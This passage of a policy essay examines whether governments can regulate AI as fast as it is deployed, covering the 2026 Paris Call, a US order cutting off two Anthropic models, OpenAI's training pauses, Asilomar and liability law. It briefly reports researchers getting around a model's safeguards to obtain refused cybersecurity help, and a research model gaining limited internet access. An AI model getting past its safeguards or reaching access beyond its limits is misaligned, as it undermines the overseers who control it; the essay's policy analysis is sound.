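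Even if governments meet this deadline, the framework will come five years after ChatGPT's release, and it may not bind anyone. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the summit was meant to produce principles and methods that each country could adapt, not a treaty or compulsory rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

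The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026, sets no deadlines. In the text reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", warnings about serious incidents, and ways to shut models down, even during training. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that Macron's office announced no timetable and no penalties.

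Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each. Two weeks later, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that eighteen heads of state and government had signed. Leaders could sign that quickly partly because the text commits them to little.

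### Decisions that came quickly

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected organisations a few days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

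Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour the researchers had found and passes such requests to an older model, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. The department let some American organisations use Mythos from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

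This case counts against two of the premises. A government reached a binding decision in hours, and a model already in use was easy to withdraw. Withdrawal was possible because customers reach Fable through computers that Anthropic controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that it would not have worked with a downloaded model. Publishing a model's weights is therefore the clearest case in AI of a decision that nobody can correct later, the kind Collingridge advised against.

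At the G7 summit that month, Macron warned President Trump that an American government able to "turn off the switch" on AI models from one day to the next would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. Most of the leading Chinese models can be downloaded. If the United States often cuts off access to American models, more foreign customers will presumably move to models that it cannot switch off.

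OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some training, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

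These pauses show that a developer can stop, change its procedures and restart within two weeks, which no legislature could do. But they interrupted the development of new models, while customers kept using the old ones. OpenAI also decided alone when each problem was solved, and its competitors were free to carry on. On balance, the pauses support the argument that companies make the important choices before public institutions do.

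The usual example of scientists who did act in time is the Asilomar conference of 1975. In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice genes from one organism into bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that a laboratory might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, until a meeting could assess them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

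About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, turned these precautions into formal guidelines in June 1976. That was less than three years after the technique appeared and six years before the first medicine made with it, human insulin, went on sale. Congress debated bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

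Asilomar shows that rules can come before deployment, but the conditions were unusually helpful. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw, and nobody was selling anything yet. The organisers also kept the agenda short by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. A similar meeting about frontier models would involve companies with investors to satisfy and products already on the market. The analogy would fit better for a single dangerous ability that no company sells yet.

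### Objections and replies

Delay is often a choice, as Ogburn's own example of workers' compensation shows. Germany had a working scheme by 1884, so Americans did not need decades to invent one. Ogburn pointed out that only workers felt the need for the law, while everyone had to agree to the change and employers expected to pay for it. More recently, California's legislature passed a safety bill for large AI models in August 2024, twenty-one months after ChatGPT's release, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law followed a year later.

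The reason a law is missing matters when choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to the public, since companies go on deploying either way. Faster procedures will not help where a government has the votes to act and prefers to wait. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes a related complaint about the EU's delay, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels postponed the rules without fixing this. If so, the extra sixteen months will lead to the same dispute in 2027.

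Fast decisions can also skip the weighing of evidence that makes them worth following. The June 2026 order was an unpublished letter, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the American government normally publishes its rules. Afterwards, more than a hundred cybersecurity experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's claim that other available models could do the same things. A short public consultation would have brought this out before millions of people lost access. The government, for its part, complained that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* (Frenkel and Swanson) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reconsider when he lifted the controls. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors can look up what would lead to another shutdown.

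On 2 June President Trump ordered a system for reviewing new AI models, under which developers may give the government access for up to thirty days before release. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. By October the government had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but objects that the system has no published criteria or time limits.

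Defenders of speed can answer that, if Amazon's discovery had been as dangerous as officials feared, three weeks of consultation would have left time for cyberattacks. This is a good reason to let officials act first in an emergency, but not to keep the criteria secret once there is no hurry. The June case shows that a government can act as fast as AI is deployed if it does not deliberate much, but not that institutions can deliberate that fast.

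Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, defends slow deliberation on other grounds. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the newest AI models within thirty days of their public release, so governments are creating some of the speed that worries them. Enow describes the fear that China's government can decide on a Monday to use a new model and have it running across the country by Friday. But systems adopted that way lack independent scrutiny, and Enow's example is China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false alarms trapped millions of people in lockdowns. That point is fair, but Enow's example of careful deliberation, the EU's treatment of bias and accountability, is less convincing now because most of those rules have yet to apply.

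Early rules can make mistakes permanent. The EU came close to this with its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which, if passed quickly, would have left it with a law organised around particular uses just as general-purpose models arrived. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold identified the strongest models of 2024 reasonably well, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The Commission can change the number without a new law, so a bad guess can be corrected. The NIH went further. Starting in 1978, it relaxed its guidelines on gene splicing as evidence accumulated that the early fears were exaggerated, which was easy to do because the guidelines were never an act of Congress.

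Liability law is the strongest objection to the claim that institutions always act too late, since a court can award damages for a harm that no legislator foresaw. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. They had sued thirteen months earlier under a 1976 copyright statute. Italy's data protection regulator acted even faster. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it blocked the service under rules that predated ChatGPT, and OpenAI made changes and restored access within a month.

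But Ogburn's figures show how poorly liability can work at scale. Before New York adopted workers' compensation, insurers there paid in about one of every eight injury cases reported to them. In Illinois, only about half of the workers who received anything got it within two years. Legal costs took between a tenth and a half of the awards. Workers also had to show who was at fault, which will often be difficult when an AI agent built and run by several companies causes harm. And damages cannot repair a catastrophe, or any other harm that costs more than the company is worth. Liability therefore covers ordinary harms fairly well without foresight, but severe harms have to be addressed by rules made in advance.

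Liability is also harder to enforce across borders. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked in Bridgetown whether a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes. But a Barbadian court would have trouble collecting from an American company. The Paris Call asks governments to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders, but does not propose how.

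### Proposals to close the gap

Many proposals would make rulemaking faster without taking power away from elected bodies. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses rules that state a broad aim and leave the details for later, which age better than detailed rules. In the same volume, *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation* (Abbott, 2011) applies a method used in environmental treaties, in which countries first agree on general principles and procedures and add specific duties afterwards. Guterres's framework would be a first stage in this method. A known weakness is that countries may never reach the second stage.

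Enow suggests standing bodies of experts that can take quick technical decisions within limits that legislators set, subject to audit. Legislators would then not need to pass a new law for every new model. Enow also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out a system under temporary rules and the regulator learns from the results. The EU's experience with sandboxes is discouraging, because the AI Act required each member state to set one up by August 2026, and the law that delayed the high-risk rules extended that deadline by a year.

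De Mooy wants the American review of new models to have published thresholds and fixed time limits. The government has long done this for encryption, publishing the key lengths above which exporters needed permission while keeping its methods of analysis secret. For AI it could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review. The Atlantic Council article goes further and recommends that Congress write the process into law, because the next president can cancel an executive measure as easily as this one issued it. These changes would cause little delay, since a company would know in advance when to expect a review.

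Faster procedures won't help poorer countries whose governments cannot find out what a model does. According to Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. The UN's July 2026 conference included 111 countries that had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of computing power, and Guterres wants a global fund so that more governments can test models themselves.

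Other proposals aim to make deployment easier to reverse. Mottley told the summit that every country buying access to an AI model should get, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" to cut it off in an emergency. Her proposal follows Collingridge's advice quite closely, although she admitted that "the horse has already bolted". The switch would stop a foreign company's service inside Barbados, but it would not help against a downloaded model, or if Washington cut off a service that Barbadian hospitals had come to rely on.

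The most ambitious proposal is to slow AI development until institutions catch up. According to Mediafax, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and SpaceX founder Elon Musk called for this in September 2026, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that President Trump brought industry leaders together that month and that they signed an agreement relying mainly on self-regulation. Guterres holds that models should not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. Slower development and wider use are compatible, because a government could restrict the training of stronger models without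 restricting the use of existing ones.

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to competitors, so a useful slowdown would have to bind most of the leading developers, including the Chinese ones. That would require the kind of agreement between states that has historically taken decades to reach. A slowdown would also need a plan for using the time. Berg's 1974 letter worked partly because it named the experiments to postpone and asked for a meeting to decide what should happen next, which the scientists did seven months later.
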